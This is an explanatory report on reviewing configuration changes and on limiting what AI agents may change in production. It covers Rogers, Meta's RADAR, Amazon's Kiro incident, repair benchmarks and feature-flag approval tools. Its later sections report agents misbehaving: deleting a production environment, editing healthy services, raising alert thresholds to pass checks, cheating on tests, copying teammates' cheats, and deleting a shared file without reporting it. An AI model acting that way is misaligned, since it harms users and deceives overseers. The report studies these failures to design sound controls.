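A closer reading might not have prevented the Rogers outage. Rogers' process already included audits of change parameters, and they did not flag the filter's deletion. A reviewer would have needed to know what the routers did by default without the filter. A laboratory test could have shown this, provided the laboratory resembled the real network.

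Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. The new one gives more weight to the type of change, and Xona Partners concluded that it would have rated this change "High".

### Fewer people reading

Meta also relies partly on past success when it lets some changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company felt it had to because developers were producing more code and the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. In one year, the number of significant lines in the average diff landed by a person rose by 106%, and diffs per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. If both averages apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier.

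Meta uses a system called RADAR to approve low-risk changes automatically. Changes written by AI must pass fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model, which must be confident that every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or improving formatting. Changes that pass all three checks go into the shared code without human review, although a person can still reject them during a short delay. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them.

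Many of the AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for one kind of task. A runbook's changes normally skip human review only if their risk scores place them among the safest 20%. Meta can relax this to the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong safety record. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected its changes.

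This is better evidence than Rogers had, because a runbook repeats the same kind of task many times. It still can't reveal a latent defect that nothing triggered during those 60 days. Rogers' staff seem to have thought they were deleting something unused, and deleting what looks unused is one of the edits that RADAR's reviewer counts as safe in code.

Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Selection could explain most of that gap, since RADAR picks the safest changes, and Adams and colleagues don't present the comparison as proof that RADAR caused it. Meta keeps some configuration files out of automatic review, but the paper lists that rule only for changes written by people. For AI-written changes, it describes a ban on particular runbooks, including ones that target sensitive areas.

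These figures measure how long changes wait and whether anyone reviews them, but not how carefully reviewers read them. Of the changes from Meta's AI tool for routine code edits, 59% were merged without a person asking for revisions. The changes could have been good, or reviewers could have approved them quickly, and probably both happened. A one-line change to a setting is easy to approve when many others are waiting for review.

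### Three kinds of configuration error

Facebook's 2015 paper, by Tang and colleagues, still helps show what a reviewer could have caught. Over three months, 16% of the company's high-impact incidents involved configuration. Configuration changes already went through the same review as code, along with several automatic checks, so the 16% reflects errors that reached production despite these safeguards. Later papers repeat the figure as if it were current. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024), for example, quotes a passage that counts a March 2019 Facebook outage within the 16%, although the outage happened four years after the figure was published.

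Facebook sorted the errors into three classes. One class, plain errors, includes typos and values outside the permitted range. A reviewer who knows the range can catch these, but software that checks every value against a written limit is more reliable than a tired reviewer. The missing zero in Setting A, the fictional shop's database timeout, is a plain error.

Subtle errors are values that look reasonable but cause trouble under load or in another system. For example, a setting that makes a program retry failed requests three times is harmless when traffic is low but can multiply the traffic to a database that is already overloaded. To catch this, a reviewer would need to know how busy the database gets and which other programs use it.

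The remaining incidents came from valid changes that exposed bugs in the code, as in Cloudflare's December outage. A reviewer can't spot such a bug by studying the new value, but can ask whether the code has ever run with that value in production. If it hasn't, the reviewer still doesn't know whether there is a bug, but has a good reason to insist on trying the change on a few machines first.

Continuous Delivery 2.0 describes a case at Facebook in which an automatic test rejected a configuration change, but an engineer ignored the result. The change then caused crashes through a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

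### What a reviewer needs to see

After the Rogers outage, CRTC's *Commission Letter addressed to Ted Woodhead (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* asked which lines the company had added or removed, why, and how it had expected the routers to behave. A reviewer could have asked the same questions the day before. Together with the other failures, they suggest six things to put next to a configuration diff:

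- **The final computed values.** These are what the machines will use after defaults, shared modules and overrides have all been applied. At Rogers, they would have shown that the routers could now pass on the internet's routes.
- **The code that reads them.** A link to the right lines is enough, with a note on whether that code has run with such a value before.
- **The users affected.** Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network, so a mistake there could take down both.
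- **The normal range.** This can come from a written limit, from past values or from measurements of current traffic.
- **The expected effect.** The author should predict something that a reviewer can check, such as a change in the error rate.
- **The way back.** Rogers had made several changes on the night of the outage, and it took about 14 hours to find the one responsible.

None of the studies above tested whether reviewers catch more errors with this information, so the argument for providing it is based on the failures themselves. An AI agent that picks a bad value can write a confident explanation of why the value is good, so the computed values and traffic measurements should come directly from the systems that hold them. The agent should supply only its reason and its prediction.

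### The database timeout, reviewed twice

Suppose an agent proposes the change to Setting A with the description "Make slow pages fail faster". The reviewer sees this:

```
- database_timeout: 2000
+ database_timeout: 200
```

The change looks fine because the new value is a round number, the file is valid, and the reason is sensible. Engineers often shorten timeouts so that customers don't stare at a blank page. But the diff doesn't show the unit or how long the database usually takes to respond. A busy reviewer would probably approve the change within seconds.

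Now suppose the same diff arrives with the six items filled in. All the details are invented, like the shop.

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Final value | 200 milliseconds on every production server, down from 2,000 |
| Code that reads it | The function behind every database request. When time runs out, it returns an error and does not retry |
| Users affected | Every customer whose page needs the database, all at once |
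| Normal range | Of the site's 1,000 requests a second, 30% need a database answer that takes between 200 and 2,000 milliseconds |
| Expected effect | "Slow pages fail faster. The overall error rate stays about the same." |
| Way back | Restore 2,000. Servers load the old value within seconds |

The agent's prediction conflicts with the traffic measurements, because 30% of requests would now fail. The reviewer can see this without being a database expert, and can reject the change or ask for a value that cuts off only the very slowest requests.

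### What review still cannot catch

The same information would help less with Setting B, the shop's fraud-score threshold. Raising the threshold is a mistake if too many of the extra orders are fraudulent, and the shop would not know that for about a month. In the meantime, sales could rise as predicted even if the change is a mistake.

Reviewers also check a value only when it is changed, and a value that is right then can become wrong when traffic grows or somebody edits a different setting. Two reviewers can each approve a change that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the other change.

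Latent defects are the hardest to find by reading because they have usually already passed at least one review, when the code was new. Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that Meta's experts examined every incident that followed an automatic approval. The footnote is loosely worded, but the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

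## What has happened when AI agents change production systems

Much of the public evidence about AI agents and outages comes from Amazon, which builds and sells coding agents and encourages its own engineers to use them. Press reports and Amazon's statements differ on how much the agents were to blame for several failures. Researchers have also given agents test systems to repair, collected the changes agents propose on GitHub, and measured how often agents weaken a check instead of doing the work.

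### The Kiro incident, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

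Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, gives a more precise account in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). He writes that Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds systems from configuration files. Rebuilding is often a sensible way to repair a test environment, because no customer depends on it, but in production customers lose the service until the new copy works.

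Amazon responded in a blog post on 20 February, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not give a duration.

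An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that allowed more than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. The broad role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why nobody stopped it. Somebody had either approved the deletion or set Kiro up to work without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

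The two accounts are mostly compatible. In Google's postmortem terms, the agent's deletion was the trigger and the overly broad role was a root cause. A role's permissions are also configuration, so one bad setting allowed the agent to do the damage. The accounts differ on whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted a production environment to fix a problem. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report gives no error rates with or without them.

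The same report describes an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon's blog post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

Kiro's action falls between a destructive command and a configuration change. In April 2026, by contrast, an agent deleted the company PocketOS's database without changing any settings.

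### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in the first week of March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Internal documents obtained by the news site Business Insider describe two of them, and only one seems to have involved AI.

On 2 March, Amazon shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported damage at about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. According to documents quoted on a blog at openclawai-io.pages.dev, Amazon Q was "one of the primary contributors" to the code change behind the outage.

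Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not give the date, but 2 March fits best. Both accounts could be true if Amazon Q gave the advice and the engineer wrote the change.

The outage on 5 March caused a reported loss of 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times the loss on 2 March. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. According to the same blog, the cause was a production configuration change that skipped Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving changes. One authorised operator was able to make the change, and no guardrail limited how far it could spread. The blog labels only the 2 March outage an AI incident.

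These details are second-hand, and Amazon's post contains no order counts. But they suggest that the week's worst outage came from the familiar mistake of letting one person change a setting everywhere. Amazon publicly attributed the outage at the time to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026), so anyone counting outages from public statements would have classified it as a code problem.

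Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that a draft of an internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the document. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a wrong one. The company's statement that only one incident involved AI doesn't show which, because it covers about a week of outages and the deleted line covered several months.

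### More review, for people and agents

After the Kiro incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access and gave staff more training. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not defined a "peer" or specified whether the rule covered access for an agent. Still, a second person would have had a good chance of stopping this change, because the danger of deleting a production environment is easier to spot than a missing zero in a timeout value.

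Amazon's retail business began a 90-day period of extra review for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers reportedly need more approvals and must document their changes in an internal tool, and the changes must pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for these systems, called this "controlled friction" and acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

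Amazon denies creating new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. It also told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The extra review seems to depend on which system a change affects, so a change made entirely by hand gets the same review.

Amazon already had an approval process, but the 5 March change went out without it. Asking for more approvals is a reasonable response to that incident, in which AI apparently played no part, but it will help only if the software blocks changes that lack them.

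Quinn objects that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. According to Roytburg, Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Some of them presumably never reviewed changes, so the effect on review is hard to estimate. Quinn does not think that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages were unusual for a large company.

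### Agents repairing live test systems

Several research groups have built copies of real systems, broken them on purpose and asked agents to repair them, because outages at one company can't show how agents usually perform.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 repair tasks in three open-source applications. Each application ran on Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of machines, and kept receiving traffic while the agent worked. The researchers checked whether the system behaved properly after the repair and whether the agent had made it safely. The best model configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Some agents misdiagnosed the fault or repaired only part of it, and others broke something else.

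A repair that breaks something else is the most worrying of these results for anyone who lets an agent change settings. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault but changes nothing leaves the system as it was. If it guesses and edits three settings, an engineer has to find the original fault and work out which edits to undo.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents for longer, on a system that kept changing while new faults arrived. In every long run, agents repaired almost none of the faults, including some they had targeted. One agent, ReAct, carried out 46 actions, 44 of which targeted faults that were never repaired.

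Agents also changed services that had nothing wrong with them. An agent called Keep-agent carried out 69 actions, and 46% of them did not target a current fault. Another agent had nearly the same figures. In one ten-minute period, Keep-agent tried to change the system an average of 5.3 times per call, and 1.8 of those attempts succeeded. The rest failed or the system rejected them.

The agents in these results ran on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and newer models may do much better. The gap between the two benchmarks probably also reflects their different tasks, since a single fault in a fresh copy of a system is easier to handle than a stream of faults in a system the agent has already been changing for an hour.

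An agent can also clear a symptom without understanding its cause, for instance by restarting a server that will soon run out of memory again. *SREGym* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, scores diagnosis and repair separately and counts a run as an end-to-end success only when the agent gets both right.

### Agents' changes to build settings

Agents leave a much larger public record on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Most studies need details such as review comments and diffs, which are available for a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular projects. About 65% of the subset comes from OpenAI's Codex and only 1% from Anthropic's Claude Code, so its averages mostly describe Codex.

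AI agents regularly change configuration files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 8,031 pull requests in the subset (24%) modified files in YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings. The study looks separately at settings for continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), the automation that builds, tests and releases software. Its researchers also collected records of 99,976 automated runs to see the results of projects' automated checks.

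A passing run is weaker evidence that an edit is correct when the edit changes CI/CD settings rather than ordinary code. These settings determine which tests run and when, so an edit that removes a failing test can produce a pass. A reviewer would need to look at the result and also compare the list of checks before and after the edit.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared an earlier sample of 567 Claude Code pull requests, from 157 open-source projects, with pull requests by people. The agent's pull requests more often improved tests, documentation or code structure, while people did more project maintenance, including CI. Barrak and colleagues found growth in agents' infrastructure changes, so that balance has probably shifted since.

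A reviewer cannot easily recognise an agent's pull request by its length either. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found relatively small differences between agents and people in the number of lines added or changed, but clearer differences in how they divided their work into commits (saved steps) and how many files they touched.

These studies separate some kinds of configuration from code, namely build settings and the files that describe servers, but none measures how changing a flag or threshold in production affected customers. When an agent turns on a flag through a direct connection to a flag service, it creates no pull request, so a GitHub dataset would miss the change.

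### Loosening the check

Suppose an engineer at the invented shop asks an agent to clear an alert that fires when more than 1% of requests fail. The alert is firing because the shortened database timeout makes 30% of requests fail. The agent could find the timeout and restore its original value. It could also clear the alert by raising the threshold to 35%, but 30% of requests would still fail.

Researchers call the second choice reward hacking, which means passing a task's check while defeating its purpose. It is hard to measure because someone has to decide whether a shortcut was legitimate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this problem by planting shortcuts in ordinary command-line tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

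In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The table shows rates for nine of the models.

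| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models in the table may be due to chance, since Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for any plausible error to explain, so the choice of model matters.

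One of the scenarios resembles the Kiro incident. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Each rate is an average over 25 different scenarios, so it can't show how often a model would loosen a limit or silence an alert. A company could get a better estimate by giving the agent a copy of the company's system, with a broken service and an editable alert, and counting how often the agent edits the alert.

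When several agents work together, one agent's shortcut can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI agent swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When this record was empty and the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round.

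Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Those agents were trying to pass tests, and a live setting might make them more careful. But a configuration repository is also a shared record, so if an agent raises an alert's threshold and a reviewer rejects the pull request, other agents may still be able to read the rejected edit.

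Users have reported similar behaviour outside the laboratory. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, labelled by a language model. It counts 622 destructive actions, 237 cases of unauthorised access and 45 of test tampering, but has no category for configuration changes. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic deletion than about a loosened limit. The collection therefore shows that these things happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

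### How agents differ from human operators

The difference in **volume** has the best numerical support. AIDev contains nearly a million pull requests by agents, and agents produced most of the recent growth in Meta's code changes. More changes cause more outages even if each change is as safe as before. If the invented shop makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, tripling its changes will raise outages from one a month to three.

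The evidence on the effect of agents' speed is less direct. A global push takes seconds whoever starts it, so an agent's speed adds little to how fast one bad value spreads. Speed matters more between changes, because an agent can make another change before the effects of the last one are visible. The invented shop learns about a bad fraud threshold after 30 days, so an agent that adjusted the threshold daily would make about 30 changes before it saw the losses from the first.

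The Kiro incident is the clearest example of an agent acting with borrowed permissions. According to Amazon employees, the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. As Amazon points out, a broad role is also dangerous in a person's hands, but an engineer may hold an unnecessary permission for years without using it. An agent that searches for any way to finish a task is more likely to use it, although nobody seems to have measured how much more likely.

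An agent knows only what it can read, so it can lack the local knowledge of experienced staff. The agent at Amazon relied on an outdated wiki page, as a new employee might have. Someone who had worked there for years might have remembered that the page was old, or asked a colleague. Local knowledge is especially important for limits and thresholds whose reasons nobody wrote down.

Ten copies of one model that read the same wiki page may well make the same mistake when setting a timeout, while ten engineers would probably make different ones. A single agent can also repeat a mistake in every service in a repository. Vaid's experiments show that agents pick up bad methods from each other. People copy shortcuts too, but all of Vaid's participants were agents, so the results can't show which group does it more.

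None of this shows that an agent's change is more likely to be wrong than a person's. To find out, a company would have to compare how often agents and people cause failures when they make similar changes to similar systems.

### What agents do better

Agents have an advantage in tedious work. Few people would have traced the old code behind Cloudflare's December outage by hand. An agent with access to the code can search for every place that uses a setting, read each one and list what would change, probably within minutes.

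DoorDash's agent for removing old feature flags partly supports this, because it had to find the code that depended on each flag and usually succeeded. An engineer supplied each flag's live value, which was the most dangerous fact to get wrong.

An agent can also run every available check on every edit, including slow ones that an engineer in a hurry would skip, but how much this helps depends on the checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that Wu runs and develops with help from Claude. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 other automatic checks. In eight weeks it still had 22 failures that no automated check detected while they were happening. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person looking at the system's output discovered roughly 70% of them.

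Wu included only failures that automated checks had missed, so the study can't show how many others the checks caught. Running more checks would not always have helped. In one case, a component looked for a file in three places, but the installation process had put it in a fourth, so the component ran unfiltered for five days. All the tests passed because their sample files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption about where the file would be.

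## Deciding which settings an agent may change alone

Companies have to decide how much freedom to give agents without knowing whether agents make more mistakes than people. They could apply the same controls to agents and people, require extra approval whenever AI is involved, or base the controls on how dangerous each setting is.

### Equal, stricter or matched to the setting

Amazon leaned towards using the same controls for agents and people after the Kiro incident, when it said that any developer tool could have misused such a broad role. According to GrowthBook's *Ship fast with a safety net*, its flag service also puts an agent's change through the same permissions, approval rules and log as a person's. Using the same controls is practical because agents often work under an engineer's account, and software can't always tell the agent from the engineer.

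Official guidance partly supports this view. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". Australia's cyber security agency published it jointly with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

But it warns that controls designed for people do not always work for agents. A company may let an engineer change every setting because it trusts the engineer to make few changes, ask a colleague when unsure and worry about causing an outage. Nobody has written these habits down as controls, and an agent with the same permissions may have none of them.

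Such differences, along with the volume and speed of agents' changes, are the reasons for requiring approval whenever AI is involved. However, the rule needs to define "involved". In March 2026 an Amazon engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover a change that the engineer then typed by hand. Engineers who find the approvals slow could also stop mentioning that they used an agent.

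The rule would also have missed Amazon's worst outage that month, which apparently did not involve AI. At the invented shop, it would hold back an agent's new wording for a button but still let a product manager raise the fraud threshold unchecked.

Controls that depend on the setting avoid this problem. The shop would protect its fraud threshold no matter who wanted to change it. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations classify agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

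*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that run networks and IT systems. It proposes a ladder of autonomy that sets out which tools an agent may use at each rung and which checks it cannot bypass. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configuration. That is a reason to be slower in granting agents permission to change settings than permission to read them.

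A company can rank a setting wrongly, as Rogers did with the filter it deleted. A ranking also doesn't account for how often settings change, which matters more when agents make the changes.

Controls should probably depend on the setting being changed, with a few additional limits for agents only. An agent should have its own identity and an hourly limit on changes, and it should never be able to edit its own permissions. All other rules should apply to people as well. For example, someone else should review a proposal to delete a production environment, even if it comes from an engineer.

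### Whether settings need different rules from code

Settings mostly need the same release discipline as code, but many companies have not applied it to them. Settings benefit more than code does from a written range that software enforces, because a number is harder to judge by reading than code is. Companies should also decide in advance which settings may need an emergency change and who may make it, because otherwise a team will invent the rules during an outage.

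Treating all configuration as one category does not work well. AWS's sample instructions for a release-review agent divide changes into critical, high and moderate risk, and class all configuration changes as "high", from feature flags to the addresses of other services. This puts a button's wording in the same group as a database timeout. The instructions also recommend putting high-risk changes behind a feature flag, which is little help when the change is to a flag.

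### Five questions about each setting

A company can rank a setting by asking five questions. It should start with the safeguard question, since the answer may settle the matter.

1. **Does it govern a safeguard?** Safeguards include alerts, access rights, rollout rules and the agent's own permissions. A bad value here may cause no harm itself but can hide or worsen the next mistake.
2. **Can someone undo the harm?** Restoring the old value is not enough if the shop has already shipped the goods or deleted the data.
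3. **How soon does harm show?** The company should use the time until somebody would actually notice, which can be much longer than the time until the harm begins.
4. **How many users does it reach?** This includes users of other services that depend on the setting.
5. **How fast does it spread?** A setting that reaches everyone in stages, with software ready to stop it, is safer than one that reaches everyone at once.

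If nobody knows the answer to a question, the company should assume the worst answer. It also shouldn't add the answers up into a score, because several good answers could then cancel out a very bad one. Rogers' algorithm had this flaw when it counted earlier successes in a change's favour.

The invented shop uses the answers to set four levels of permission. It accepts a delay of at most one hour before harm shows, and it treats 1% of customers as a small group. Another company would need to choose its own numbers.

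| Permission | Which settings | Examples at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Change alone | Not a safeguard. Harm shows within an hour, the old value ends it, and it reaches under 1% of customers before software can stop it | The delivery-date flag, for staff accounts only |
| Change within fixed bounds | As above, but the change can reach more customers before anything stops it | Setting A, between 2,000 and 3,000 milliseconds. The recommendations panel, which the agent may turn off but not on |
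| Propose for approval | Harm takes more than an hour to show, or the old value does not undo it, or the setting is a safeguard | Setting B, alert thresholds, staff access rights, rollout rules |
| Never change | Controls on the agent itself | Its permissions, its log, its hourly limit, the approval rules and this table |

Setting A, the database timeout, affects every customer, but any harm from a bad value would show quickly and be easy to stop. The agent may therefore change it without asking, as long as the value stays between 2,000 and 3,000 milliseconds. The lower bound prevents the agent from cutting off customers whose pages need nearly two seconds, and the upper bound prevents slow requests from tying up the servers for too long. Software would reject the agent's proposed 200 milliseconds, so nobody would have to notice the missing zero.

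AWS gives an example much like Setting A. Somebody lowers a timeout flag from 2,000 milliseconds to 30, and a service starts returning errors. An agent connects the errors to the flag and recommends restoring the old value, which an engineer does. Under the shop's rules, the agent could have restored the value itself but could not have lowered it in the first place.

The agent should need approval to change Setting B, the fraud threshold, because the setting is a safeguard and the harm from a bad change is slow to appear and hard to undo. Any one of these reasons would be enough. The shop should also make the agent wait for a month of results before proposing another change.

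By these questions, the Google policy that caused the June 2025 outage would have needed fixed bounds, because it reached every region within seconds. The policy contained blank fields, so a rule against them would have rejected it. The questions could have missed the risk in the Cloudflare edit that caused the December 2025 outage. Engineers could honestly have answered that turning off an internal tool affected no customers, but the kill switch they used reached every server. A company should therefore ask the questions about both the feature affected and the system that delivers the change.

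Ranking DoorDash's 56,000 flags one at a time would take more than 4,600 hours at five minutes each. It is more realistic to rank groups of similar settings, such as all release flags for one page, and require approval for changes to any setting that nobody has ranked yet. People can also rank new flags as they create them, when they still remember what each flag is for.

### Enforcing the permissions

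The limits in the table take effect only when software enforces them. The agent's instructions are a poor place for these limits because an agent can misread or ignore them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

#### A separate identity and short-lived access

Each agent should have its own account and credentials instead of borrowing an engineer's. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it.

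Many products do not work this way. ConfigCat's hosted agent connection uses the permissions of the person who signed in and requires a new sign-in only after 14 days of inactivity. An agent that somebody uses every week could therefore keep its access indefinitely.

The standards are still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project at NIST, the US standards body. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes the project as still seeking comments.

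Companies can issue narrow credentials that expire when the job ends without waiting for a standard. The software should also check the agent's permission at every request. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent could keep using a permission after someone withdraws it.

Narrowing an agent's access also means limiting its tools. LaunchDarkly offers agents tools for permanently deleting a flag and for inviting people to the company's account, even as administrators. An agent that adjusts timeouts needs neither, and it could use the invitation tool to add people who can approve its changes. AWS recommends that companies connecting an agent to LaunchDarkly choose specific tools for production instead of allowing them all. For its own experiments, AWS built a server whose code restricts it to one repository, one branch and one application, so the limits don't depend on the agent understanding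 them.

#### Proposing and applying

An agent can prepare a change without permission to make it. In LaunchDarkly, the agent submits a request containing the exact edit. A person approves or rejects it, and the agent can apply the edit only after approval. No tool lets the agent approve a request itself. This protection works only if the company has required approval for the environment being changed. Otherwise, the agent's instruction to turn on a flag takes effect immediately.

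An approval should cover only the version the reviewer saw. Kisfaludi's *Introducing Approval Flow & Scheduled Changes for Feature Flags* explains that ConfigCat cancels an approval if the owner edits the request afterwards. If somebody changes the flag in the meantime, the owner must update the request before anyone can apply it. According to Datadog's *Feature Flags Approvals*, users can apply an approved change at any later time. This is convenient, but a timeout that suited October traffic may be wrong for the Christmas rush, so approvals for such settings should expire.

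Giving the agent its own identity can weaken the rule that two people must consider a change. Datadog requires approval from another user who has permission to edit the flag. If the agent counts as a user, the engineer who asked the agent for the change could approve it without a second person looking at it. The software needs to record who asked for the change and stop that person from approving it.

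#### Hourly limits and logs

Limiting the size of each change is not enough, because an agent can make many small ones. If the shop allowed any cut of up to 10%, an agent could bring the database timeout from 2,000 milliseconds to below 200 in 22 changes. Fixed bounds on the value prevent this, and a limit on how often the agent can make changes gives people time to notice a problem. That limit should depend on how soon any harm would show. The shop might allow two changes an hour to Setting A but only one a month to Setting B.

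The log should name the agent, the person who asked for the change and anyone who approved it. It should also keep the original request, since "make slow pages fail faster" would explain a strange timeout better than the number alone. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete one. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested a way to interrupt or halt an agent. To be useful in an emergency, this should stop the agent's current task and cancel its credentials, since another copy of the agent might otherwise carry on.

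### What approval costs

Suppose the shop's people and agents make 200 changes a day. If a person spends three minutes approving each one, approval takes ten hours a day, which is more than one full-time job. If only the riskiest tenth need approval, those 20 changes take one hour. The shop could then have someone spend ten minutes on each, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day.

The drawback of this saving is that some dangerous changes will be in the nine-tenths that nobody reads. The shop makes 50,000 changes over 250 working days. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, there are 50 to find. A reviewer who reads every change quickly and catches 30% of the dangerous ones finds 15.

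Suppose the ranking sends 40 of the 50 to a person. The reviewer has to catch 38% of those to do as well as before, which seems achievable with more time for each. But if the ranking sends only 20, which is roughly how well Meta's newer risk score does for code, the reviewer has to catch 75%, and that would be hard. A company should therefore check its ranking against past incidents before relying on it, and the changes that skip approval still need automatic checks.

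#### Approvals without reading

Three minutes is also only an assumption. A reviewer with 200 requests might spend ten seconds on each, finish in 33 minutes and approve nearly all of them. Most of the changes are harmless, so the reviewer will usually be right and has little reason to slow down. The company's approvals then look careful although the reviewer checked very little, which may be worse than having no approvals if engineers skip their own checks as a result.

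Some products try to prevent this. According to CloudBees' *Flag approval requests and reviews*, its feature-flag service requires reviewers to write a comment before approving or rejecting a change. This makes reviewers pause, but a comment as short as "looks good" meets the requirement.

Better measures are how long reviewers keep a request open and how often they reject one. The shop could also occasionally submit a proposal with a known mistake and have software block it even if a reviewer approves it. Airports test their security staff in a similar way by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

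Reducing the number of approval requests would probably help most. When an agent keeps asking for permission to make the same safe change, the company should set bounds within which the agent can make that change without asking a person.

#### Emergencies

Requiring approval can be dangerous when a system is already failing. Kisfaludi mentions a team that abandoned another service's approval process because it was too cumbersome during incidents. ConfigCat therefore lets chosen people skip approval. Datadog has a similar permission, which also lets holders turn off a flag's approval requirement, and advises companies to treat it as highly sensitive. Agents should not have either permission.

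CloudBees locks a flag while a change awaits approval but still lets people turn the flag off, in case of an emergency. This exception is sensible because turning off a new feature usually returns customers to something that worked. Turning a flag off is not always safe, as Cloudflare found with its kill switch in December 2025, so a company should test the off position before letting anyone use it without approval.

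### What flag services and cloud vendors offer

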